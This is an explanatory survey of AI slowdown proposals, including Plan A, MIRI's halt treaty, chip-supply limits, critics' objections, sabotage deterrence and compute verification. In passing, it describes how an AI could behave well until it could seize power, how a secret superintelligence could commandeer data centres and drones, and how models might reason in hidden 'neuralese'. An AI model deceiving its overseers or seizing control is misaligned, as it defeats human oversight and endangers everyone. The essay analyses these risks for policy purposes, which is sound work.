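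Some invented numbers show why the third premise matters. If governments raise the ceiling ten times, and each increase has a 2 percent chance of passing the dangerous level unnoticed, the total risk is about 18 percent. Governments that halt first must still make the same ten increases later. If better science has cut the risk of each one to 0.2 percent by then, the total is about 2 percent. The halt helps only as much as researchers can learn during it, and Plan A argues that they would learn much more with capable AIs to study and work with.

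The uncertainty also affects MIRI's limit. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models below it to be safe with current algorithms, and they wanted a margin in case algorithms improve. They were cautious because a limit set too high could do far more harm than one set too low. A critic could answer that the 50 to 100 models that had already passed this limit by mid-2025 haven't caused a catastrophe, so a higher limit might also be safe.

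A further reason to stop early is that a dangerous model is hard to control once it exists. Governments would then have to monitor what people do with it as well as what they train. The draft concentrates on training because, as of August 2025, running existing models didn't seem likely to bring superintelligence much closer. That assumption has become less safe as AI takes over more research tasks, so a halt that began now might need the more intrusive controls that the draft was meant to avoid.

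The draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have had years of success, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, and governments can prevent misuse. Development might then resume in a single project under global monitoring. Researchers probably could not test methods for superintelligence without building more capable AI, so the decision to lift the restrictions would probably still require some judgement about systems nobody had seen.

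### How MIRI's assumptions differ from those of other plans

The main reason Scher and colleagues give for their stricter plan is that nobody knows how hard alignment is. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, so they would prepare for a long halt and shorten it if alignment work went well.

Plan A relies on AI to do most of the alignment research, and Scher and colleagues also doubt that it can. Early human-level systems might not solve alignment quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. The systems would also have to share their developers' goals or do useful work despite having other goals, and Scher and colleagues consider both unlikely. They say automated alignment research might succeed if developers were much more careful than today, but they would not rely on it.

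Some plans would monitor only new chips and let the old ones shrink as a share of the total. MIRI would track down the old chips too, because the danger depends on how many chips someone can hide, not on their share of the world's stock. It also rejects waiting for clearer warning signs, because delay would allow more chips to spread and give governments time to build secret facilities. MIRI argues that better defences would not be enough either, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, may always be easier to use than to defend against.

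Scher and colleagues concede that their plan has substantial drawbacks. People would forgo the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections could expose secrets. Governments could abuse their new authority to track chips and researchers, although Scher and colleagues think uncontrolled development would concentrate power far more. They say restricting research is normally a bad idea and admit that the world doesn't yet have the political will for the agreement, which they would introduce in stages.

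They also accept some danger to preserve the benefits of existing AI. A country that left the agreement would still have its chips and might build superintelligence before others could stop it. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could add a decade or more to that attempt, but everyone would lose their safe uses. The scheme would weaken if developers found a way to build powerful AI with little compute.

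### MIRI's four trajectories

The draft grew out of a broader comparison. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda with about 400 open questions, MIRI's Technical Governance Team describes four directions that AI development could take:

- **Off Switch and Halt:** states build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development, then use them.
- **US National Project:** the American government races to build advanced AI and gain control over its development worldwide.
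- **Light-Touch:** private companies continue with little government intervention.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** countries slow each other down by threatening to disrupt any project that gets too far ahead.

The team rated each of them on four risks:

| Trajectory | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Off Switch and Halt** | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
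| **US National Project** | High | Low | High | High |
| **Light-Touch** | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| **Threat of Sabotage** | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The team concludes that every trajectory except Off Switch and Halt carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Its risk ratings are judgements rather than calculations, and the low ones seem to depend on states being able to establish and maintain the halt. It lists difficult implementation among the drawbacks and says that a halt is not a complete strategy.

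The comparison is more useful for arguing against racing than against Plan A, because none of the four options is an international deal under which AI keeps advancing. Light-Touch resembles Plan D, and the US National Project has much in common with Plan B. The team also argues that humanity should build the off switch even if people disagree about whether to use it, because the same powers would help governments deal with terrorism and international instability. Supporters of several plans could accept this more modest recommendation.

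### Plan S in *AI 2040*

MIRI's draft is the most detailed version of what *AI 2040* calls Plan S. The AI Futures Project team would prefer Plan S if a deal looked stable and more capable AIs looked unhelpful or too dangerous. The team is unsure on both points, but it thinks Plan A, done well, would probably prevent both a loss of control and an extreme concentration of power. It thinks even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so. According to Axios, the team believes people can delay superintelligence but can't prevent it.

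The team's preferred version of Plan S takes account of this. States would stop making frontier AI more capable, spend several years working out a safe way forward, and then resume. This is close to Plan A with a longer halt at the start. MIRI also wants development to resume eventually, so the two groups differ mainly on how much researchers should understand before it does.

An early collapse isn't clearly worse under Plan S than under Plan A. If a deal failed after ten years of Plan A, the race would restart from much more capable AIs, and how safe that was would depend on whether governments had really destroyed the new data centres. After a ten-year halt, developers would start from older models but might have learned less about alignment. One of the scenario's authors made this point about alignment in the comments on the AI Futures Project announcement, arguing that a deal brings much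 less benefit if nobody advances AI or uses it heavily for research.

A commenter there proposed making Plan S last longer by having governments destroy many existing AI chips, the factories that make advanced chips and the specialised machines inside those factories. The commenter estimated that if the deal collapsed, rebuilding all this and training frontier models again would take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to negotiate a new deal.

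The AI Futures Project side replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. Their main worry was a covert project with about 100,000 chips, which would be tiny beside the legal data centres in Plan A but might confer real power in a world without an AI industry. The commenter answered that many hidden chips would break within about five years, and that spies would have a better than 70 percent chance of finding the project. The commenter's figures are guesses, but the exchange shows that a stricter halt makes a sudden restart less likely while making each hidden chip more valuable.

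### What to do with the extra decades

A long halt is worthwhile only if the world is better prepared when it ends. MIRI would use the time for alignment research, stronger international cooperation and protection of critical infrastructure. The commenter who wanted to dismantle the chip industry expected much of the improvement to happen anyway. If the United States and China were as friendly in 2126 as France and Germany are now, the commenter would feel much better about slowly resuming AI development.

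The most disputed proposal is human intelligence enhancement, through biological or other technology. One reader asked the AI Futures Project team why Plan S left it out. The reader imagined raising everyone's intelligence by three standard deviations, or 45 IQ points, which would bring an average person to about the level of today's top 0.1 percent. If everyone were instead 45 points less intelligent, the reader argued, nobody would notice the danger of superintelligence, so a population 45 points more intelligent would probably find solutions nobody has thought of yet. The reader concluded that people should postpone the decision to build superintelligence, much as someone who is drunk or tired should postpone an irreversible decision.

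Kokotajlo thinks enhancing human intelligence is one of several ways to prepare, and not an especially important one. He also lists better public reasoning, reliable lie detectors, monitoring that protects privacy, and shifting the burden of proof so that developers must show their systems are safe. He warns that more intelligent people might build superintelligence faster. Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic are already very intelligent, and he sees a positive correlation between high IQ and taking part in the race. He agrees that perfectly intelligent people would understand the danger, but he is unsure whether a smaller improvement would help at all.

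Part of the disagreement came from a misunderstanding about scale. Kokotajlo had first pictured a small group of exceptionally gifted children. He thinks raising the whole population by three standard deviations would take at least about 40 years even if everything went extremely quickly, because most people would have to see the first enhanced generation grow up before accepting the technology. He considers it very unlikely even within 60 years.

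The prospects for raising human intelligence differ by method. A reader called kman, who had co-written an optimistic post about editing the genes of adults, now thinks this would need major breakthroughs. He thinks genetic changes made before birth will quite likely work within a couple of decades. Another commenter thought such methods could probably raise intelligence by three to six standard deviations in the first generation. Kokotajlo doesn't expect devices that connect brains to computers to raise it by three or four standard deviations, and says he would probably have written a different scenario if he did.

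If genetic enhancement before birth worked in 20 years and the first children began research at 25, even a small group of enhanced researchers would not start until the early 2070s. A halt would have to last about 45 years to benefit from their work, longer than the START nuclear treaties, which lasted roughly 30. The reader who proposed enhancement thought this might be necessary because humanity could be further from solving alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon.

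## The case for limiting chips instead of algorithms

Plan A lets the world's supply of AI chips grow and tries to hold back algorithms. In July 2026 the nonprofit Forethought published *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, in which its researcher Tom Davidson argued that governments should instead ban new data centres and chip factories, and then let AI become more capable slowly through better algorithms.

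Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A and agrees that AI progress has to slow down at some point, but he worries about what happens if the slowdown fails. His title refers to a city that halts a fire at its gates and then builds enormous structures out of dry wood to study the fire. The wood represents the compute that Plan A adds while it holds off an intelligence explosion.

### The arithmetic of the overhang

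In Plan A, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and then by 25 to 100 percent a year until 2040. Three years of fivefold growth multiply it by about 125. A fourth such year, followed by six years at about 60 percent, multiplies it by another 80. Davidson rounds both figures to 100, which gives 10,000 times as much compute in 2040 as in 2030.

He combines this with an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A 100-fold increase (two tenfold steps) therefore makes it 25 times as fast, and a 10,000-fold increase (four steps) makes it 625 times as fast. An explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030 would last about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

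More generally, if each tenfold increase makes the explosion *k* times as fast, then after *n* such increases an explosion that would have taken a year takes 365/*k*ⁿ days. That length depends heavily on *k*. Kokotajlo's rough guess for research speed in general was 3, and the AI Futures Project's range for the explosion goes up to 8.

| Speed-up from ten times the compute | Length in 2033 | Length in 2040 |
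|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 8 | 6 days | 2 hours |

The shortest times are not believable as forecasts because they assume that only compute limits the pace. Some steps take time however many chips there are, such as waiting for the results of one experiment before designing the next. The calculation also counts every chip in the world, though this matters less. In Plan A the American share of compute falls from 80 percent to 35 percent by 2040, so an American project acting alone would need about a day instead of 14 hours.

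The faster a project could reach superintelligence, the less stable the pause would be. If one could do it within a week, a rival that suspected it of trying would be tempted to move first. More companies and countries would also have enough chips and knowledge to try. Plan A's defence is mutually assured compute destruction, an arrangement to destroy the new data centres, but Davidson doubts that governments would carry it out.

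The less dangerous AI would be without a deal, the more risk the overhang could add. If an ordinary intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster one can add at most one percentage point, but it could add far more if the risk is 10 percent. The increase could be largest if there would otherwise be no explosion at all. One of the strongest objections to a software-driven explosion, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), is that research may stall without more chips for experiments. Plan A would supply those chips in advance. People who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming therefore have a particularly good reason to oppose the buildup.

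### Published but banned methods

Under Plan A, dangerous algorithms would accumulate along with chips. The plan bans their use but still has companies publish them, so a country that broke the deal could start using all the banned methods at once. Davidson thinks this would give it a big advantage almost instantly.

Those methods might help less in combination than their separate gains suggest. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments from a 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. One set of changes to the transformer would have made training 3.5 times as efficient if their separate gains had multiplied, but together they made it only 1.3 times as efficient.

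Other methods become more valuable as compute grows. The transformer needed about 6 times less compute than the design it replaced in training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 28 times less in runs of 10¹⁷ FLOP. The paper's estimate for the scale at which Google introduced it in 2017 is 91 times less. A method that looked only moderately dangerous when regulators banned it in 2031 could be much more powerful on 2038 chips. But "instantly" is probably too strong, because a country that broke the deal would still have to train a new model with a combination of methods that nobody had tried at full scale.

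### Software scaling against hardware scaling

Davidson calls Plan A's approach hardware scaling and his alternative software scaling. If the stock of chips were fixed, a collapse of the deal would not make a decade's worth of new compute available, so nobody would have to bomb data centres to keep that compute from being used.

He concedes that the main drawback of limiting chips is that capability gained through compute is probably safer than capability gained through better algorithms. Developers with plenty of chips can run very large models with a readable chain of thought, but those with few chips need more from each one, so they might turn to "neuralese", in which a model passes its reasoning along as internal numbers instead of words.

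Developers can also use spare compute for other precautions. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests using AIs to watch for rogue agents and limiting how much information AIs inside a company can pass on. It also raises the possibility of companies agreeing to use safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient. A developer whose compute had grown 100-fold could switch to those algorithms and still be ten times better off than before, whereas the switch would set a developer with frozen hardware back tenfold.

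Davidson answers that people will eventually have to learn how to align neuralese systems, since a powerful method that nobody dares to use is also an overhang. Under Plan A, highly capable AIs with readable reasoning would do that work, but more and more compute would be available to anyone who broke the deal. Under software scaling, less capable AIs would help with the alignment work, and governments would find it easier to go slowly or stop. He isn't sure which approach is safer.

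Davidson would limit leaks to covert projects by improving security and favouring algorithms that work only with large amounts of compute. Companies could also design their chips and software together, so that stolen software would run very inefficiently on other hardware.

He recommends allowing software progress first because governments could change their minds later. If neuralese proved too hard to align, they could allow more chips instead, although building them would take a while. If governments allowed more chips first and then found that they couldn't detect cheating quickly enough, they would have to destroy valuable data centres and factories, which they would be very reluctant to do. Waiting to allow more chips would also show whether covert projects can be eliminated and whether companies can develop software that is useless to thieves.

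This argument is good but incomplete, because governments can't take back an algorithm, whereas they could destroy chips, however reluctantly. If they switched to scaling hardware after ten years of scaling software, the new chips would run much better algorithms than those of 2030, which could make a later intelligence explosion faster. Software scaling keeps both paths open only if the world can live with the methods found along the way.

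### Whether scarce chips would slow software

A hardware freeze would keep the one-year explosion from speeding up to two weeks, but it would not prevent the explosion itself. Software progress would still have to slow, and chip limits might partly achieve this because researchers need compute for experiments.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this with a standard equation from economics:

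dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here *A* is the efficiency of algorithms, *E* is the compute used for experiments and *t* is time. The positive number β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If *E* grows at a steady rate, *A* eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. If *E* stops growing, algorithms keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

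Suppose β is 1 and algorithms have been doubling in efficiency every year. After ten more years, they would be about 1,000 times as efficient if compute kept growing, but about eight times as efficient if compute were frozen. This is encouraging for chip limits, but the equation has no term for researchers, whether human or AI, so it leaves out the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion.

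The historical evidence also suggests that algorithmic progress depends heavily on compute. According to Forethought's notes, algorithms for the first stage of training became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, as training runs grew. If runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been only 155-fold, nearly all of it from the transformer, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. There is much less evidence about later stages of training, including the reinforcement learning that taught models to reason.

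If future algorithms behave the same way, capping compute would work better than MIRI assumed when it decided that governments must also restrict research. Plan A would undermine its own attempt to slow algorithms down by raising the largest training runs from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² FLOP by 2035. With that much compute, even a badly built transformer would clearly beat the older design, so researchers could hardly miss the next improvement of that kind.

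Other evidence is less favourable to chip limits. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett, who also co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, catalogued 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute they took to develop. The paper concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Davidson doesn't expect the dependence on compute to prevent an explosion either. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Training runs don't grow much in that time, so larger runs can explain little of the measured progress. He wants companies to publish data that would test this guess.

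A chip freeze would therefore probably need a second rule about what people do with the chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes one for AI companies. Auditors would verify how each company divides its compute among customers, safety work and research that makes AI more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year is probably too little and would use it to set up Plan A or Plan S.

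### Plan A*

A collaborator who worked on *AI 2040* for many months prefers stricter chip limits. The collaborator's "Plan A*", described in the discussion of the AI Futures Project announcement, keeps much of Plan A but doesn't try to stop algorithmic progress. Instead, governments would restrict the supply of chips so heavily that algorithms would improve much more slowly. The collaborator thinks that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years.

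The comment gives no calculation, but the AI Futures Project's estimates allow a rough check. Its best guess is that an explosion takes six times as long with a tenth of the research compute. At that rate, stretching a one-year explosion to between 15 and 30 years would require cutting research compute by a factor of about 30 to 80. The necessary cut might be smaller, because some of the delay could come before the explosion began. Even so, a freeze at the 2030 level would probably not be enough, and governments would have to take chips away from researchers or let the total stock shrink.

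In the AI Futures Project's suggestions for further research, Larsen cites Davidson's criticism and says that limiting compute would be easier to enforce than the published plan. He would like someone to write a full scenario based on limiting compute.

### Dismantling the chip industry

The commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion who proposed destroying chips, factories and the machines inside them has little faith that any government could regulate algorithms. The commenter imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training dataset. Academics suspect that the company's model has become more capable, but standard tests don't show it. The American regulator has 200 employees, who are also dealing with complaints about biased models and a data centre that harms fish. By the time the regulator begins talks with India, European and American companies have copied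 the method. The commenter thinks such a system could slow progress by a factor of two at most, and trusts governments much more to control physical objects.

The most important of these objects are extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits on chips. The commenter would also destroy the equipment for building them and disperse the teams that know how they work. Another reader pointed to press reports that China had built a prototype by 2025 and hoped to make working chips with it by 2028. By that reader's account, China began around 2019 and had help from former employees of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines. If China meets its 2028 goal, it will have taken about nine years with that help, so the commenter's estimate of 10 to 20 years to rebuild the whole industry is plausible.

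The damage would reach far beyond AI. The same reader proposed shutting down an older generation of lithography machines as well, and expected this to take new technology back to roughly the level of 2005. A milder option is to ban research into better chips. One critic of Plan S argued that if chips kept improving during a long halt and the halt then collapsed, the explosion that followed would be much faster, so the halt might do more harm than good.

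Kokotajlo worries that a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would matter more after dismantling, because it would hold a larger share of the world's compute. In the scenario, the world has compute equal to about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, so a covert project with 100,000 would have one two-thousandth of the total. Plan A's 10,000-fold growth would reduce that share to about one twenty-millionth. If dismantling instead left only a million chips in legal use, the hidden cluster would be a tenth as large as everything else combined. Kokotajlo imagines such a project in 2040 that has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient since 2030 and is a few years from automating AI research, while official talks about restarting development drag on.

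The commenter replied that a secret superintelligence would be more dangerous under Plan A, because it could take over some of the vast legal data centres and use an existing army of robots and drones. Without these, it would have to build its own industry, and other countries would probably notice. This is a strong reply unless the superintelligence could do without much industry. Dismantling the legal data centres would increase a secret project's share of the world's compute without giving it more chips.

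### The three designs compared

The proposals for limiting chips are much less detailed than Plan A or MIRI's draft. Neither Davidson's proposal nor Plan A* sets a maximum size for training runs or a rule for model weights.

| | Plan A | MIRI's draft treaty | Chip limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Supply grows at an agreed rate, in inspected sites | Clusters larger than 16 H100s move to declared sites; production continues under monitoring, perhaps with a cap | Davidson bans new data centres and chip factories; Plan A* heavily restricts supply |
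| **Training** | New models under a shared ceiling, with a halt in 2029 and a long pause from about 2035 | New models above 10²⁴ FLOP banned, with a stricter limit for further training of existing models | New models allowed, within the limits of scarce compute |
| **Algorithms** | Research allowed, but regulators ban methods they consider too dangerous | Research into more efficient general-purpose AI controlled or banned | Main source of progress; Davidson would advance them slowly, while Plan A* relies on scarce chips to slow them |
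| **Use of existing models** | Allowed, with monitoring of risky uses | Allowed | No specific limit |
| **Publication** | Required for nearly all research | Banned for the most dangerous research | Davidson favours tighter security; Plan A* has no stated rule |
| **Model weights** | Companies keep frontier weights secret | Public copies of older models stay in use, but large modifications are banned | No specific rule |

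## The case against an enforced slowdown

Plan A, MIRI's draft and the proposals to limit chips all assume that AI will soon become dangerous and that governments can reduce the danger by slowing AI development together. Some opponents reject the first assumption. Others accept it but think markets, American power or the threat of sabotage would protect people better than a treaty.

### Doubts about superintelligence

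In a post that thezvi quotes, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, wrote that *AI 2040* seemed so implausible to him that he wasn't sure where to start. He described an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like him who don't, and said each side finds the other's intuition baffling.

A reader of thezvi's post who works on deploying AI gave a more concrete reason for doubt. Legal liability, purchasing rules, unwritten knowledge and organisational habit limit how much a capable model changes in practice. The reader thinks companies have needed more people to install AI as models became more capable. AI had completed only 16 percent of the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects. AI might overcome the obstacles to deployment by itself, but the reader doubts that intelligence can solve problems of trust and liability.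 New companies built around AI might replace the old ones, but such changes have taken decades.

This argument applies less to AI research. An AI company that automates its own research doesn't have to persuade outside customers, so the obstacles are smallest where an intelligence explosion would start.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the same doubt into a general theory in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations adopt new methods slowly. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to cope with many kinds of unexpected developments. They argue that drastic interventions against superintelligence would "make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025). In that case, they expect AI to cause harms like those of earlier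 technologies, such as increased inequality.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. That may be true, but it isn't evidence about AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves told readers not to adopt their view just because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them, since one product shouldn't change anyone's forecast much. The same caution applies to people who shorten their timelines after every impressive release.

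Other critics doubt the intelligence explosion itself. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that returns to AI research diminish so steeply that better software alone is unlikely to cause one. He says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff, a risk of losing control and AI that might plausibly want to do harm. Krier, the Google DeepMind critic, thinks superintelligence need not be a single entity with drives of its own, and he doesn't expect a sudden leap. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the scenario contains many AIs with different goals, and predicts a smooth acceleration over months or years. Companies could settle much of this by measuring whether research speeds up as AI does more of it.

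Both sides agree that Plan A would be unjustified if the sceptics are right. One of thezvi's readers suggested that a pause might still be useful against lesser harms such as mass cyberattacks, but dealing with those doesn't require a ten-year treaty.

### Adapting as problems appear

Some opponents of an enforced slowdown believe in superintelligence. In the discussion of the reply to Krier, one of the scenario's authors guessed that almost every disagreement came down to whether superintelligence was real. A reader answered that they firmly believed in it and still doubted the plan.

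Tabarrok's case against early intervention relies on the market. Customers want AI that does what they ask, so he expects alignment to keep improving along with capability, as it has so far. He would not weaken property rights or give new institutions a lot of power just to gain time to work out what to do. He would first need an extremely clear view of both the risks and the solutions.

The usual economic reply is that companies do too little to protect people who aren't their customers. AI adds a problem of its own, because customers can reward only the good behaviour they see, and a system that behaved well until it could seize power would satisfy them completely. Market pressure is therefore a good reason to expect reliable products, but a much weaker reason to expect safe superintelligence.

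Krier would let society adapt by trial and error, with precautions for a narrow set of risks such as biosecurity. He says governments usually draft strategies that keep their options open, whereas Plan A fixes too much in advance. He also thinks its rules would defeat their own purpose. Forced publication would discourage companies from inventing new methods, and he compares capping capabilities to spread AI more widely with imposing rent control to increase the housing supply.

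An older essay, *AI pause will likely backfire*, predicts that a pause would send alignment research into a "winter", in which plausible but false theories become orthodoxy because nobody can test them. This is a serious objection to MIRI's halt, but a weaker one to Plan A, under which training of new models continues until the mid-2030s.

According to the scenario, Plan A allows far more trial and error than a race does. Developers in a race would have a few months at most to try out alignment strategies, whereas Plan A would give them ten more years. This answers Krier well, but only for the period after the deal begins. As one reader pointed out, compulsory transparency is itself a very big change to make at the start.

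In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander defends the plan as a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician suggests banning data centres or dropping safety rules to compete with China, he wants voters to ask where that would lead and whether the result would be as good as Plan A. thezvi points to Covid, when governments adopted lockdowns and huge cash payments that had seemed unthinkable a few months earlier. He thinks more planning in January and February 2020 would have been extremely valuable.

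Covid supports preparing a slowdown more than starting one, and Krier says he doesn't object to preparation. The remaining disagreement is whether a clear warning would come early enough to act on. A serious but survivable accident would support those who want to adapt. Several more years without one would prove little, because Kokotajlo expects dangerous AI to look harmless.

### What delay would cost

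If superintelligence could cure most diseases, people would die during a slowdown who would otherwise have been saved. A rough calculation shows how much a slowdown would have to improve safety to make up for these deaths.

About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths from the year it arrived, a ten-year delay would lead to 300 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, cutting the chance of human extinction by 3.75 percentage points would save the same number of lives on average.

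| Delay | Benefits before superintelligence | Lives lost | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | None | 300 million | 3.8 points |
| 10 years | Top-expert AI saves half as many lives in the last five years | 225 million | 2.8 points |
| 30 years | None | 900 million | 11 points |

These figures slightly overstate the harm from delay, because early superintelligence would save nobody if it killed everyone first. They also leave out future generations. Anyone who gives those generations much weight will accept a long delay for a tiny reduction in risk.

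On these assumptions, someone who thinks Plan A would reduce the risk by only one percentage point should oppose it for the sake of people alive today. MIRI considers a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, but by this measure even eliminating that risk would not justify a 30-year halt. Such a halt could be justified only if the risk were higher, future people were given some weight, or existing AI produced large medical gains.

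Delay would also slow economic growth. Kokotajlo's reply, according to Semafor, is "We're not exactly de-growthers". He argues that people can enjoy the abundance only if they avoid the risks. Rodriguez and Cox note that the economy would still roughly double every year during the slowdown. Suppose it would otherwise grow by 150 percent a year. After five years it would be 98 times its original size without the slowdown and 32 times with it. The slower economy would be a third as large, but it would reach 98 times its original size about 19 months later. At today's growth rate of 3 percent a year, the economy would grow by only 16 percent over the same five years.

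That reply depends on the scenario's disputed growth forecast, which assumes that people adopt AI quickly. But slow adoption would also make delay less harmful, since hospitals and regulators would take years to use what superintelligence discovered. A critic can't consistently argue both that institutions will hold AI back for decades and that every year of delay leads to 30 million deaths.

### American leadership as the better protection

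President Trump wants the United States to stay ahead in AI and opposes international regulation of it. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that on November 19 he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management. Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

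Trump is more open to rules at home. Ten days earlier, Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. His objection to cooperation is more basic. In September, he said that a country in the lead doesn't open its technology to its rival (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). The White House has also tried to stop other governments from building institutions. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) cites an official who said Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies.

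Trump has also said that winning the race would itself help with the risks, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) similarly claims that continued American leadership will do more for global AI safety than further treaties. *The Nuclear Non-proliferation Treaty and existential AGI risk* (2023), a Marginal Revolution blog post, goes further, arguing that the more dangerous AI is, the stronger the case for "America First", and that anyone who disagrees must show why another approach would manage the danger better.

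The most forceful argument against a slowdown comes from Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who is quoted in *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026). If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have caught up by building more. But better AI helps to build better AI, so a country that fell behind might never catch up. Brose accepts the premise of an intelligence explosion and concludes that slowing down would be too dangerous for the United States.

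Bauschard (2026) responds in *The Race to What?* by questioning whether an AI powerful enough to outweigh armies, factories and alliances would remain under American control. The choice between racing and a deal can depend on the answer. Suppose the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning a race. If it then has a 90 percent chance of controlling what it builds, racing gives it a 72 percent chance of having a superintelligence it controls. If the chance of control is only 40 percent, that figure falls to 32 percent. A deal with a 50 percent chance of a good outcome would be worse than racing in the first case and better in the second.

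Supporters of a treaty also say that opponents often attack the wrong proposal. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary supporter complains that almost nobody wants the United States to stop alone, and that the activist group Pause AI asks for a treaty that China signs. Thiessen's warning that Americans will lose the race if they slow down applies to such a treaty only if China cheats or refuses to sign. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) claim that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat.

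The history of nuclear weapons gives opponents some support. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* points out that five recognised states had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was ratified and that four more have acquired them since. It argues that American power did far more than the treaty to limit their spread. Four more nuclear states in over half a century may be a good record, but controls on superintelligence would need a better one if a single violator could endanger everyone.

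An article in Lawfare replies that American superiority brings only marginal benefits, while the idea of a race encourages shortcuts and makes every policy choice look like a contest. Research on alignment could show how likely the winner would be to keep control of its AI, but not how much worse a Chinese victory would be than an American one, because that is partly a political judgement.

### Deterrence by sabotage

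In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. If one state bids for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project, first through espionage and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking its data centres. Each state holds back because it expects this response. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Each government decides for itself what counts as a bid for dominance and relies on its spies to detect one, whereas under a negotiated cap both sides accept the same limit and inspectors check compliance.

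This appeals to a government that rejects international regulation, but a mistake could start a war. The rival must also notice in time, and a better algorithm is easier to hide than the large data centre it runs in. On *AI 2040*'s default path, two months separate top-expert AI from superintelligence, which would leave little time to find the project, interpret the evidence and decide to attack.

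Deterrence can also work alongside an agreement, as in Plan A's mutually assured compute destruction, where inspections would supply information that spies might miss. Krier mocks the proposal to put data centres in Mongolia and Canada as part of this arrangement. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, sees some merit in it, because a power could not use it to cut off its enemies without shutting down everyone's compute. The agencies that know how well governments can see inside a rival's AI programme rarely publish that information.

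### Agreeing on the evidence in advance

Buterin doesn't know whether AI is a normal technology or superintelligence is near. He suggests that the two camps agree now on a list of alarming events, such as an extreme pandemic or unemployment above 25 percent. If enough of them happened within a set period, everyone would become much more open to a slowdown. Both camps could accept this, since sceptics expect that the events won't happen and worriers expect that they will.

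Thezvi replies that it is hard to find anyone who can make such a bargain and be trusted to honour it, since people have rushed past earlier red lines almost without noticing. The choice of events also matters. An intelligence explosion could begin while unemployment was still low, because AI companies are automating their own research first. A measure of how fast AI research is moving would give an earlier warning.

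One of the scenario's authors has made the more modest request that critics say when they expect AI to pass specific milestones, even if their answer is "in hundreds of years or never". The author acknowledges that some critics may reject the milestones as the wrong way to think about AI, but the rest would at least have made predictions that events could prove wrong.

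## Could cheating be detected?

Governments that expect each other to cheat will sign a slowdown only if they think they would notice any cheating. Most verification plans focus on chips. The United Nations' scientific brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains why. Large-scale AI development needs big clusters of chips, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Governments can also withhold chips more easily than algorithms, which anyone can copy. Inspectors can measure compute too, for example in operations per second.

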